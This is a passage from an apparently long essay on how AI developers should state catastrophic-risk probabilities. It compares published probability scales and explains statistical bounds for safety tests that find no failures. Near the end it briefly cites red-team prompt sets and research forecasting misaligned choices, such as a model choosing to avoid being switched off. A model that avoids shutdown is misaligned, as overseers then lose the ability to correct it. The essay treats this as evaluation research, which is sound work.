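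A small gap of this kind can account for most of the expected events. Suppose the coding agent's rate of one event per million tasks depends on a permission check that stops most deletions. The check is off for 2% of tasks, and the rate on those tasks is 100 per million. The overall rate is then about 3 per million (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100), so the company should expect about 6 events a year instead of 2. About two-thirds of those 6 would come from the tasks without the check.

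### Marginal and absolute risk

The figures so far cover one company's coding agent. A regulator also has to ask what would happen without it. Suppose ten companies sell equally reliable agents, each handling 2 million tasks a year. If one company withdrew, its customers would take nine-tenths of their tasks to its rivals and do the rest safely by hand. Of the 2 events a year now expected from its agent, 1.8 would still be expected from its rivals' agents. The company's marginal risk is therefore 0.2 events a year, while the absolute risk across the market is 20 events a year.

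If the market grows to fifty such companies, the absolute risk rises to 100 events a year, but each company's marginal risk is still 0.2. All fifty can truthfully report that they add very little. Their marginal figures add up to 10, so the other 90 events don't appear in any company's marginal figure.

The regulator can use the marginal figure to predict what an order against one company would achieve, which in this case is very little. The absolute figure helps the regulator decide whether the risk from the market as a whole is tolerable, and so whether to make rules for every company.

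Anthropic decided to report both after changing its own commitments. It had promised to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise in February, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The coding-agent market can illustrate this argument if we change the numbers so that the nine rivals' agents fail three times as often as the safer company's. If the safer company withdrew, there would be 5.4 events a year among its former customers instead of 2, so its marginal risk is −3.4 events a year.

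That result depends heavily on what the company assumes its customers and rivals would do, and the company has an interest in the answer. The result also treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed, although a strong new product may push them to release theirs sooner. Mowshowitz objects separately, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that if Anthropic does less than it recommends for the whole industry to keep the risk low, its precautions are presumably insufficient by its own standard.

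Anthropic's policy includes a check on marginal arguments. If the company finds that the absolute risk across the industry is high and relies partly on a marginal argument to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about its rivals' models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to make the public aware of the danger. But Anthropic decides whether the absolute risk is high enough for these duties to apply.

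Anthropic also uses "absolute risk" in more than one sense. In its February report, the term means the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In its policy's section on assessing each threat, the term means the risk that remains from Anthropic's own models after safeguards. For the safer company in the second market, the remaining risk is 2 events a year, and the risk if all ten companies were like it is 20. The actual total is 56 (2 + 9 × 6), because each of its nine rivals has a risk of 6 events a year. A regulator who mistook either of the first two figures for the actual total would greatly underestimate it.

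### When definitions change between editions

Developers have to revise their definitions as they learn, but a revision can hide a change in the risk. Suppose three-quarters of the coding agent's events are honest mistakes, and the company decides to leave these out of its next report. Over the same year, events of every kind become twice as frequent. Under the original definition, the rate rises from 1 to 2 per million tasks, but the published rate falls from 1 to 0.5.

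Between February and July, Anthropic made its threshold for novel weapons narrower in one respect and broader in another. In February it applied to models that could "significantly help" capable groups make weapons with effects far beyond those of COVID-19. By July a model had to stand in for scarce human experts to count, and Mowshowitz worries that this leaves out other routes to a weapon. But Anthropic also lowered the required severity to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A reader who sees "not crossed" under both wordings therefore can't tell how much of the original concern the second finding covers.

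The threshold for automated AI research also changed. In February, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The July version can be met by passing either of two tests. The first is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, or is about to, compared with both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase. A year at twice the 2018–2024 pace could therefore pass the February test but fail the second July test, if progress had already sped up for other reasons. Anthropic admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

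Anthropic dates these changes in a public log and lists the threshold changes near the start of its August report, so a careful reader can find them. To see their effect, the reader would also need the previous assessment redone under the new definition. The coding-agent company could provide this in one line by reporting last year's rate excluding honest mistakes, 0.25 per million, next to this year's 0.5.

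## Choosing between words, numbers and ranges

After defining the event, the exposure and the period, an author has to state the probability so that readers understand it as intended. Several professions have tried tying ordinary words to numerical ranges. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent gives an early reason for this in *Words of Estimative Probability*. He had helped to write an official estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a senior policy official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

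In an early survey, the CIA asked analysts and policy staff to put figures on phrases such as "unlikely" and "next few years". The two groups agreed on some phrases, and both typically put "unlikely" at 20%. Respondents had more trouble with phrases about time. Only 7% thought "next few years" was too vague to measure, but 19% took it to mean two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five.

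### Five published scales

The best-known scale belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets it out for the scientists who write the panel's reports. American intelligence analysts follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adapted the IPCC's scale for its own scientists, and *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) explains how to use it.

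The other two scales deal with rarer events. The European Commission sets the words that describe how often a medicine causes a side effect, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) repeats them in its template for product information. Aircraft makers can use guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *AC 25.1309-1B*, to show that aircraft systems are safe enough.

| Scale | What the probability refers to | Terms and ranges |
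|---|---|---|
| Climate assessments | An outcome or a finding | Virtually certain, 99% to 100%; very likely, 90% to 100%; likely, 66% to 100%; about as likely as not, 33% to 66%; unlikely, 0% to 33%; very unlikely, 0% to 10%; exceptionally unlikely, 0% to 1% |
| US intelligence | An event or development | Almost certain, 95% to 99%; very likely, 80% to 95%; likely, 55% to 80%; roughly even chance, 45% to 55%; unlikely, 20% to 45%; very unlikely, 5% to 20%; almost no chance, 1% to 5% |
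| European food safety | The answer to a question, or a quantity | Almost certain, 99% to 100%; extremely likely, 95% to 99%; very likely, 90% to 95%; likely, 66% to 90%; about as likely as not, 33% to 66%; unlikely, 10% to 33%; very unlikely, 5% to 10%; extremely unlikely, 1% to 5%; almost impossible, 0% to 1% |
| EU medicine leaflets | A patient having the side effect | Very common, at least 1 in 10; common, 1 in 100 to 1 in 10; uncommon, 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100; rare, 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000; very rare, below 1 in 10,000 |
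| Aircraft failures | A failure condition, per flight hour | Probable, 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000; remote, 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000; extremely remote, 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 10 million; extremely improbable, 1 in 1 billion or less |

Probability words can mean different things in different fields. An event with a 3% chance is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, "extremely unlikely" on EFSA's and "almost no chance" in an American intelligence report. A side effect with the same chance is listed as "common" in a European medicine leaflet. In the answer option that METR suggested for Anthropic's staff survey, "very unlikely" meant below 1%. An author who writes "very unlikely" without a range therefore can't count on readers from other fields to understand it as intended.

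The IPCC's ranges also overlap. Anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely", and "very unlikely" has an upper limit of 10% but no lower limit. EFSA split the same scale into separate bands, so its "very unlikely" means 5–10%. Readers of a safety claim often want an upper limit, but they can't tell from it whether the author thinks the chance is 9% or 0.001%.

Verbal scales distinguish poorly between low probabilities, which matters a great deal for catastrophes. Suppose an AI system could cause a disaster that kills 10 million people. At a 10% chance per year, the expected number of deaths is 1 million a year. At 1 in 10,000 it is 1,000, and at 1 in a million it is 10. The IPCC's "very unlikely" covers all three probabilities. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 1% down, and the American directive has no term for probabilities below 1%.

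Aviation divides the region below 1 in 100,000 per flight hour into three bands, each at least a hundred times less probable than the one above. The FAA also defines each term by what would happen over an aircraft type's working life. For example, an "extremely improbable" failure is one that nobody expects to occur during the operational life of every aircraft of that type. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours (60 million hours in total), a failure with a probability of 1 in 10 million per hour would occur about six times. At 1 in 1 billion per hour, there would be about a 6% chance of it occurring at all.

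So an event that is "extremely improbable" per flight hour can be "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale over the life of the fleet. The aviation scale looks far stricter mostly because it uses a much smaller unit of exposure. The same effect appears with the coding agent from the previous section. Its chance of destroying a given customer's data in a year is 1 in 2,000, which is "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale and "rare" on the medicines scale. The chance that it destroys at least one customer's data in a year is 86%, which is "likely" on the IPCC's scale. A developer who borrows aviation's words or numbers also needs to choose a unit of exposure to replace the flight hour.

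### Keeping likelihood and confidence apart

The IPCC has a separate scale for how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate agreement about the finding as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to judge their confidence on five levels, from "very low" to "very high". The 2005 guidance defined each confidence level numerically, but Mastrandrea and colleagues later removed the numbers and told authors not to treat confidence as a probability.

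Authors should give the likelihood of an event only when they have high or very high confidence in that estimate. They then don't need to state their confidence. When they know a quantity only to an order of magnitude, they should explain their assumptions and, if they can, state their confidence. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only the levels of evidence and agreement.

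A developer who copied the IPCC's likelihood table without these rules would adopt only part of the IPCC's system. Under them, most claims about AI catastrophe wouldn't qualify for a likelihood term, because the evidence is thin and experts disagree. But a company about to release a model has to act on some view of the probability, however weak its evidence, and readers have good reason to want to know that view.

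EFSA's method suits this situation better. Its scientists combine as many uncertainties as they can into one probability, usually a range, which expresses their judgement. They describe in words any uncertainties they couldn't include. Weak evidence therefore produces a wide range, and if they can't narrow it from 0–100%, they report that the assessment is inconclusive. However, a single range doesn't show why it is wide, so the IPCC's ratings of evidence and agreement are worth adding.

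Readers can still confuse confidence with risk. An IPCC report uses "low" and "very low" as confidence levels, while a developer's report uses them as risk labels, so readers can easily misread "low risk, low confidence" as doubly reassuring. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, and requires them to explain the basis for their confidence. A National Intelligence University report lists the flawed pre-war estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, from October 2002, among those that used confidence language without explaining it.

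Hart and colleagues suggest giving certainty as a percentage and the rate of harm as a frequency, so that readers don't confuse the two when they appear in one sentence. A panel might be 90% certain that a virus will affect at most 3 in 10,000 sheep. The coding-agent company could likewise write that it is 90% certain that at most 3 tasks in a million end in a major loss.

The IPCC kept the 2010 likelihood scale for its sixth assessment. It agreed on the outlines of its seventh in February 2025 and appears not to have replaced the 2010 guidance note so far. Mastrandrea has since worked with Miersch, Lamb and colleagues on how to apply the existing guidance to studies of whether climate policies work (*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*).

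### What readers make of the words

A published scale only helps if readers use it. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) tested how more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages interpreted sentences from an IPCC report. Participants estimated the probability each sentence conveyed. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they overestimated the probability of events the IPCC called unlikely. Participants who saw the numerical range printed beside each probability phrase came closer to the IPCC's meaning and told the phrases apart better than those who had access to a table defining the phrases.

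*Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu et al., 2009) reports an earlier experiment with 223 people, whose interpretations of probability phrases also varied with their views on climate change. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase helped regardless of those views. This is encouraging for AI, where readers also disagree strongly before they open the document.

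People can greatly overestimate a small probability when it is described in words. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told each of 120 patients taking statins about one side effect, using either the official word for its frequency or a number. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put its chance at 34% on average, while those who saw the number put it at 8%. For pancreatitis, which is "rare", the averages were 18% and 2%.

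"Rare" means at most 1 in 1,000, so patients who saw the word and put the risk at 18% on average overestimated it at least 180 times over. Those who saw the number were still at least 20 times too high. Averaging explains part of the error, because when the true figure is close to zero, guesses can hardly be too low, and a few answers of "50%" pull the average up. Even so, a patient who thinks a dangerous side effect has an 18% chance may well stop taking a useful medicine. AI developers should likewise expect a figure such as 1 in 10,000 to reduce readers' errors but not remove them.

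Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may interpret likelihood words differently depending on how bad they think the consequences would be. Even within one document, "very unlikely" could then suggest one probability for a software fault and another for an engineered pandemic.

Adding a word to a numerical range can make a document easier to read, but it seems to add little accuracy. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested several formats on about 1,200 people, including words with a lookup table, words with ranges in the text, and ranges alone. Ranges in the text brought readers closer to the intended meaning than words did, and ranges alone did at least as well as words and ranges together.

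Hart and colleagues recommend that writers who use both a number and a word put the number first, as in "66–90% certain (likely)", because English readers then interpret the statement more consistently. They also tell press officers never to replace a number with a word. EFSA similarly tells its scientists to report the numerical range every time. If a developer gives "1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000" in its technical report but "very low" in its blog post, it loses most of the benefit of the range, since far more people will read the blog post.

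In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that stating uncertainty reduced people's trust in figures and their source only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words instead of a numerical range. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in all, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on topics such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty, and noticed the uncertainty when the text mentioned it. These results are relevant to developers who might worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust in them.

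This is good evidence that an honest range does little damage, at least for facts from sources with no obvious stake in them. But Van der Bles and colleagues didn't test ranges from a company rating the danger of its own product, which does have a stake. Readers might reward the company for candour, or might take a wide range as proof that it doesn't understand its own models.

Earlier work that Hart and colleagues review found that people accepted uncertainty that came from the scientific process more readily than uncertainty caused by a government's failure to act. Hart and colleagues therefore suggest saying what the authorities are doing about an uncertainty. However, EFSA only assesses risks and has to coordinate with the Commission before it can say anything about managing them. AI developers both assess and manage risks, so they can say in the same paragraph what they don't know and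 what they are doing about it.

Hart and colleagues acknowledge that most of the studies measured how people felt about a risk after reading about it, not whether they had understood the message. They also acknowledge that few studies looked at probabilities that express an expert's judgement about a single event. AI developers have to report this kind of probability.

### The objection that numbers are falsely precise

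Many experts resist giving numerical probabilities because a number can suggest they know more than they do. If a stranger says there is a 12.4% chance of famine in a distant country, listeners will assume the stranger has studied it, since guesses are rarely that precise. The same goes for a developer who puts the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 0.03%.

Intelligence agencies have argued for half a century about how to express probability. In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main report series, according to an article published by the CIA. In The Cipher Brief, an analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments argues that the probability bands now used in American intelligence require finer distinctions than anyone can make about human behaviour. The analyst also reports that only a tiny percentage of those assessments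 used the official framework.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) tested whether finer distinctions carry any information. The researchers rounded 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics to a few categories like those that intelligence analysts use, then compared their accuracy before and after. Rounding consistently made the forecasts worse. The loss was largest for the best forecasters. With seven categories, it was only about 1% for typical ones. The analyst in The Cipher Brief may be right about what most colleagues can do, but even ordinary forecasters lost a little information through rounding. The complaint that hardly anyone uses the framework is harder to answer.

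These results are weaker evidence about catastrophes than they first seem. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster rounds it to 5%. This 500-fold error adds about 0.0025 to the forecaster's average score. Giving 60% to an event with a true chance of 50% adds 0.01, four times as much. So a tournament can show that rounding near the middle of the scale does little harm, but enormous errors at the bottom barely affect its scores. For a harm costing $1 billion, rounding 1 in 10,000 to 5% raises the estimated expected loss from $100,000 to $50 million.

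Authors can avoid false precision and still use numbers. They can round, and Hart and colleagues advise one or two significant figures at most. "About 1 in 3,000" implies less knowledge than "0.0332%", and a bare order of magnitude implies less still. If the author can't choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, a range covering both accurately states what the author believes. "Very low" is less accurate because it also covers values the author has ruled out.

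An author who gives a range should also say how likely the true value is to fall inside it. EFSA discourages its scientists from giving a range without this probability, because readers can't tell whether the true value is almost certain to be in the range or merely likely to be. When a range is wide, the values near the top contribute most of the average risk. If an author thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, the average is about 1 in 200. A reader who picked the middle of the range on a scale of powers of ten would get about 1 in 3,000 and underestimate the risk by a factor of 16. The author should therefore give the average as well as the range, and say that it is an average.

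Authors can also show how tentative an estimate is by saying how much it might change with more work. This is the most useful method for deciding what to do next. An author could write, "Our estimate is 1 in 1,000 a year. Another month of testing could change it tenfold in either direction." This tells the reader that the estimate is rough and that another month of testing would be worthwhile. An author who expects a month of work to change nothing either has a very solid estimate or doesn't know how to improve it, and should say which.

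A statement about how much further testing might change a risk estimate has to be consistent with the estimate. An author who expects testing to raise the figure on average should already report a higher one. Suppose a month of testing will change an estimate of 1 in 1,000 to either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, equals the present estimate only if the increase has a 1 in 11 chance and the decrease a 10 in 11 chance. So "tenfold in either direction" shouldn't mean that both are equally likely. An author who thinks they are should report about 1 in 200.

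A more serious form of the objection is that once a document contains a calculation, people may argue about the calculation and stop asking whether it describes the real system. The FAA, which works with smaller probabilities than anyone else in the table, shares this concern. When it first attached numbers to its terms in 1982, it intended them to supplement engineering judgement, and it still holds that a calculation alone generally can't show that a failure is extremely improbable. It also doesn't normally accept that any single failure is so improbable that the design can ignore it, whatever the calculated figure. Aircraft makers therefore have to explain how the design prevents one fault from destroying the aircraft, and the number has to agree with that explanation.

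AI developers could use numbers in the same way. A figure is most useful when an engineer can trace it to particular assumptions and see which ones affect it most. If nobody at the company can explain why the figure is 1 in 10,000 and not 1 in 100, the objectors are right about that figure, and the company should widen the range until it can defend both ends or report that it can't give a probability.

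### A standard scale for AI

Some people working on AI safety have proposed that the field adopt standard probability terms, with the IPCC's as the default. The case for this is fairly good. Climate scientists have used such terms for about thirty years in a field full of political argument, officials already know them, and any shared scale would make developers' statements easier to compare. For everyday claims, such as a forecast that a new model will match a competitor's by the end of the year, the IPCC's terms would clearly improve on undefined ones.

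They work much less well for the claims that matter most in a risk report. Nearly every probability of catastrophe that a developer could defend publishing would fall in the lowest band, 0–1%, so a thousandfold increase in the risk might not change the label. A developer could also call a 9% chance of catastrophe "very unlikely" and still follow the standard. Adding terms such as "extraordinarily unlikely" for smaller probabilities wouldn't help much, because the medicine experiment suggests that readers have little sense of how small a probability such words mean and would still need the numbers.

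A usable scale for rare harms would therefore define its bands with numbers. Bands that each cover a factor of ten are coarse enough for rough judgements but still show changes that matter. Six of them would run from above 1 in 10 to below 1 in 100,000, for a defined harm over a defined period. Neutral names such as "band 3" would be safer than familiar words, which already have meanings in other fields. The definition of the event, not the band, should specify the severity of the harm, so that readers can compare probabilities without wondering whether "low" refers to the chance or the damage.

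The scale would need a rule for estimates that span several bands. European medicine regulators have cautious rules for this. When sources give different frequencies, the company normally uses the highest. If none of 3,600 patients had the side effect, the company must call it "rare" rather than "very rare", because the data can't exclude a rate of up to 1 in 1,200. Readers can rely on such a label not to understate how common the side effect could be, given the data, but they can't tell from it whether any patient has had the side effect.

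Reporting two bands would solve that problem. Suppose a developer's best estimate is 1 in 3,000 a year, and it is 95% certain that the figure is below 1 in 300. It could report "1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year, and with 95% certainty no higher than 1 in 100". If later incidents made the developer less confident but didn't change its best estimate, only the second figure would rise. Readers of Anthropic's August report saw a single label move from "very low" to "low", so they couldn't tell whether the best estimate had risen or only confidence in it had fallen.

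Medicine regulators also have a category for side effects whose frequency can't be estimated from the available data. The leaflet lists the frequency as "not known" and explains why. The Commission bars companies from reassuring readers with general phrases such as "well tolerated". An AI scale needs both rules. Without a "not known" category, an author with no basis for an estimate has to choose a band anyway, and will probably choose a reassuring one. Some developers might use "not known" to avoid an embarrassing figure, so they should have to say what evidence is missing and what they would need to obtain it.

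All this would be much more useful if several developers used the same scale and kept it unchanged between editions. Someone should also test the scale on officials and journalists before they have to rely on it, because published experiments offer little guidance on how people interpret a 1 in 10,000 chance of something that has never happened. Until a shared scale exists, a developer can get most of the benefit by printing the range next to each label.

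## Stating what test results can and cannot bound

A developer needs evidence for the range it prints next to a label, and the first evidence is usually a test. Suppose the coding-agent company runs its agent on 3,000 test tasks and the agent destroys no data. The company can't conclude that the rate is zero. At the agent's true rate of one event per million tasks, the agent would get through 99.7% of such tests without destroying data. At a rate a hundred times higher, it would still get through 74% of them, so a clean result does little to show which of the two rates is right. The result is much better evidence against very high rates, and the company can calculate how high a rate has to be for the test to count strongly against it.

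### The bound from a test with no failures

If the tasks are independent and each has a chance *p* of ending in a failure, the chance that all *n* tasks go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

At any failure rate above *p*, more than 95% of tests with *n* trials would have produced at least one failure. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

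For 3,000 clean tasks, the limit is about 0.1%. Customers give the agent 2 million tasks a year, so a 0.1% rate would mean 2,000 events a year. To bound the expected number at one event a year, the company would need about 6 million clean tasks, or three years' worth of customer use. If the agent fails once per million tasks, the company would almost certainly not get that result however much it tested, because the agent would fail about six times in 6 million tasks.

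Most public safety tests are smaller than the one in this example. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a model that gives no harmful answers on it could still answer 1 in 701 prompts harmfully. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, and a model that answers harmfully once per 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of passing it without a failure. The sets are more useful for bounding common failures. If a model gives no harmful answers, 299 prompts are enough to bound the rate at 1%, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large. Developers already have what they need to report these bounds.

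The 3/*n* limit is one-sided, which suits a claim that the risk is no higher than some value. Many statistical programs give a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end and puts the upper limit at about 3.7/*n*. For 3,000 tasks with no failures, the one-sided limit is 0.1% and the two-sided upper limit is 0.12%. Either limit is fine if the author says which one it is.

The company may have good reasons, such as the design of its permission check, to expect far fewer losses than the 2,000 a year that its test can't rule out. If it builds those reasons into a prior and reports a smaller upper limit, it should also give the upper limit from the test alone, so that readers can judge the other reasons separately.

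### When the test finds a few failures

The Clopper–Pearson method, often called the exact method, extends this reasoning to tests with failures. If the test found *k* failures in *n* tasks, the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of *k* or fewer failures is 5%:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summing over *i* from 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* tasks fail. When *k* is zero, the sum has only one term, (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the equation is the same as before. Standard software solves the equation for other values of *k*.

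| Failures in 3,000 tasks | Observed rate | 95% upper limit | Events this would allow in 2 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% | 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 3,200 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 4,200 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% | 7,000 |

One failure raises the limit by a little over half, so reporting it weakens a developer's claim less than the developer might fear. The developer may still be tempted to fix the fault, rerun the test and publish only the clean result. Suppose it tests 14 versions of the agent this way, but the fixes don't help and every version still fails on average once per 1,000 tasks. Each version has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure, so there is about an even chance that at least one will do so. The developer should therefore report how many versions it tested and the results for all of them.

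The usual error bars for test scores are no use when a test finds no failures. They rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. For an observed failure rate *r* in *n* tasks, the standard error is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If *r* is zero, the standard error is also zero and the interval has no width.

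*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this happening on a real test of 20 questions. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated 80,000 small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. For general use, they prefer either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a different approximation that works well for small samples, because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For an upper limit on a serious harm, that extra width is acceptable because Clopper–Pearson keeps its stated level of confidence.

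With thousands of questions, the usual error bars work well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score. He also gives a formula for how many questions a comparison needs. In his example, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two models 80% of the time takes about 970 independent questions. Under the same assumptions, a test with 100 questions would reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. A developer who writes that a new model "showed no increase" in dangerous knowledge over the last one should therefore state the smallest increase the test could reliably have detected.

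### Related tasks count for less

These formulas count independent tasks, but developers often write many test items from one template or take several from the same source. If the agent handles one version of a task safely, it will probably handle the other versions safely too, so each extra version adds little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

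Here, *m* is the number of items in each group and *ρ* is how closely results within a group agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

The correction can be large. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated *ρ* at 0.74 for a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants. The design effect for 100 problems from 10 templates is then about 7.7, so they are worth about 13 independent problems. Scores on such tests had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 for 100 problems from 100 templates. The usual 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

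Coding tasks from the same software project were much less alike. Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random.

Suppose the coding-agent company made its 3,000 tasks by writing 30 variants of each of 100 templates, and *ρ* is 0.5. The design effect is 15.5 and the effective sample is about 190 tasks, so the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. But the company can't estimate *ρ* from this test, because with no failures there is no variation to compare within and between templates.

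Qiu proposes using results from earlier systems. In the coding test, results from ten such systems were enough to predict, to within 3%, how much a typical new system's scores would vary, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. A company without such results could be cautious and count only the templates. With 100 clean templates, the limit is about 3%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which checks how often an evaluation method reports an effect that isn't there, shows how much the choice of unit matters. It found no false alarms in 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component separately under each set of conditions gave 54 results with no false alarms and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its verdict on the 20 components and compares the limit with a tolerance of 20% chosen in advance. This is good practice, because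 an author who picks the unit or the tolerance after seeing the results can usually find a combination that passes.

Repeated attempts at a single task are an extreme case of related items. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines selected zero and near-zero results published by developers. OpenAI's came from many runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the difficulty. Readers can't put any of these counts into the formula as if they were independent trials. Some reports give only "0%", without the number of trials or how the developer rounded, and this doesn't necessarily mean zero failures, because 14 failures in 3,000 tasks also round to 0%.

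Even with the right count, an author has to decide what the interval describes. Statistical guidance by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. NIST's summary of the guidance, *New Report*, shows that intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for which questions happened to be in the test. Some pairs of models differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

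A safety claim nearly always needs the generalized quantity, because customers will ask questions that aren't in the test. Keller and colleagues also show how to narrow these intervals with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how hard each question is and how able each system is. These models require further assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a separate draft open for comment until March 2026, covers running benchmarks more broadly. According to Executive Gov, it recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and not extending conclusions beyond what the benchmark covers.

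### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer can't run 6 million tasks on every new model, but it can learn more from each task than whether the model passed. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a prompt that produces a safe answer in a test might produce a dangerous one once in 10,000 runs. A test with no failures doesn't distinguish that prompt from one that is always safe.

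In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to predict failures at a larger scale. They first estimate each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single run of it produces the harmful behaviour. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of prompts, and extrapolate to larger numbers.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 of the coding agent's test tasks have at least a 10^−6 chance of failure per run, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10^−4 chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to shrink by about the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If that pattern held, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 tasks would have at least a 10^−2.7 chance of failure (about 1 in 460), and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 at least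 a 10^−1.8 chance (about 1 in 60). The company would probably have seen no failures in its test but would have good reason to expect some in deployment.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and made forecasts from small samples. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts for the most dangerous single prompt were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. They also had some success forecasting misaligned choices, such as a model choosing to avoid being switched off, though only on multiple-choice questions.

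These results are useful, but a forecast of this kind isn't an upper limit. The rule of three holds however the risk is spread across independent tasks, whereas the forecast depends on a pattern continuing beyond the data. The forecast is based on the ten riskiest prompts, so a few unusual ones can shift it a lot. Jones and colleagues didn't give uncertainty ranges for their forecasts. They tested the method on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. Going from 3,000 tasks to 2 million is just within that range, but going to billions of queries isn't.

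The number of test runs required is another obstacle. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model in a single pass. A coding agent can destroy a database in many ways over many steps, so the company would have to run each task many times. It would also have to assume that customers' tasks resemble the test tasks and, for deliberate misuse, that attackers don't adapt to the model.

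### What the interval doesn't cover

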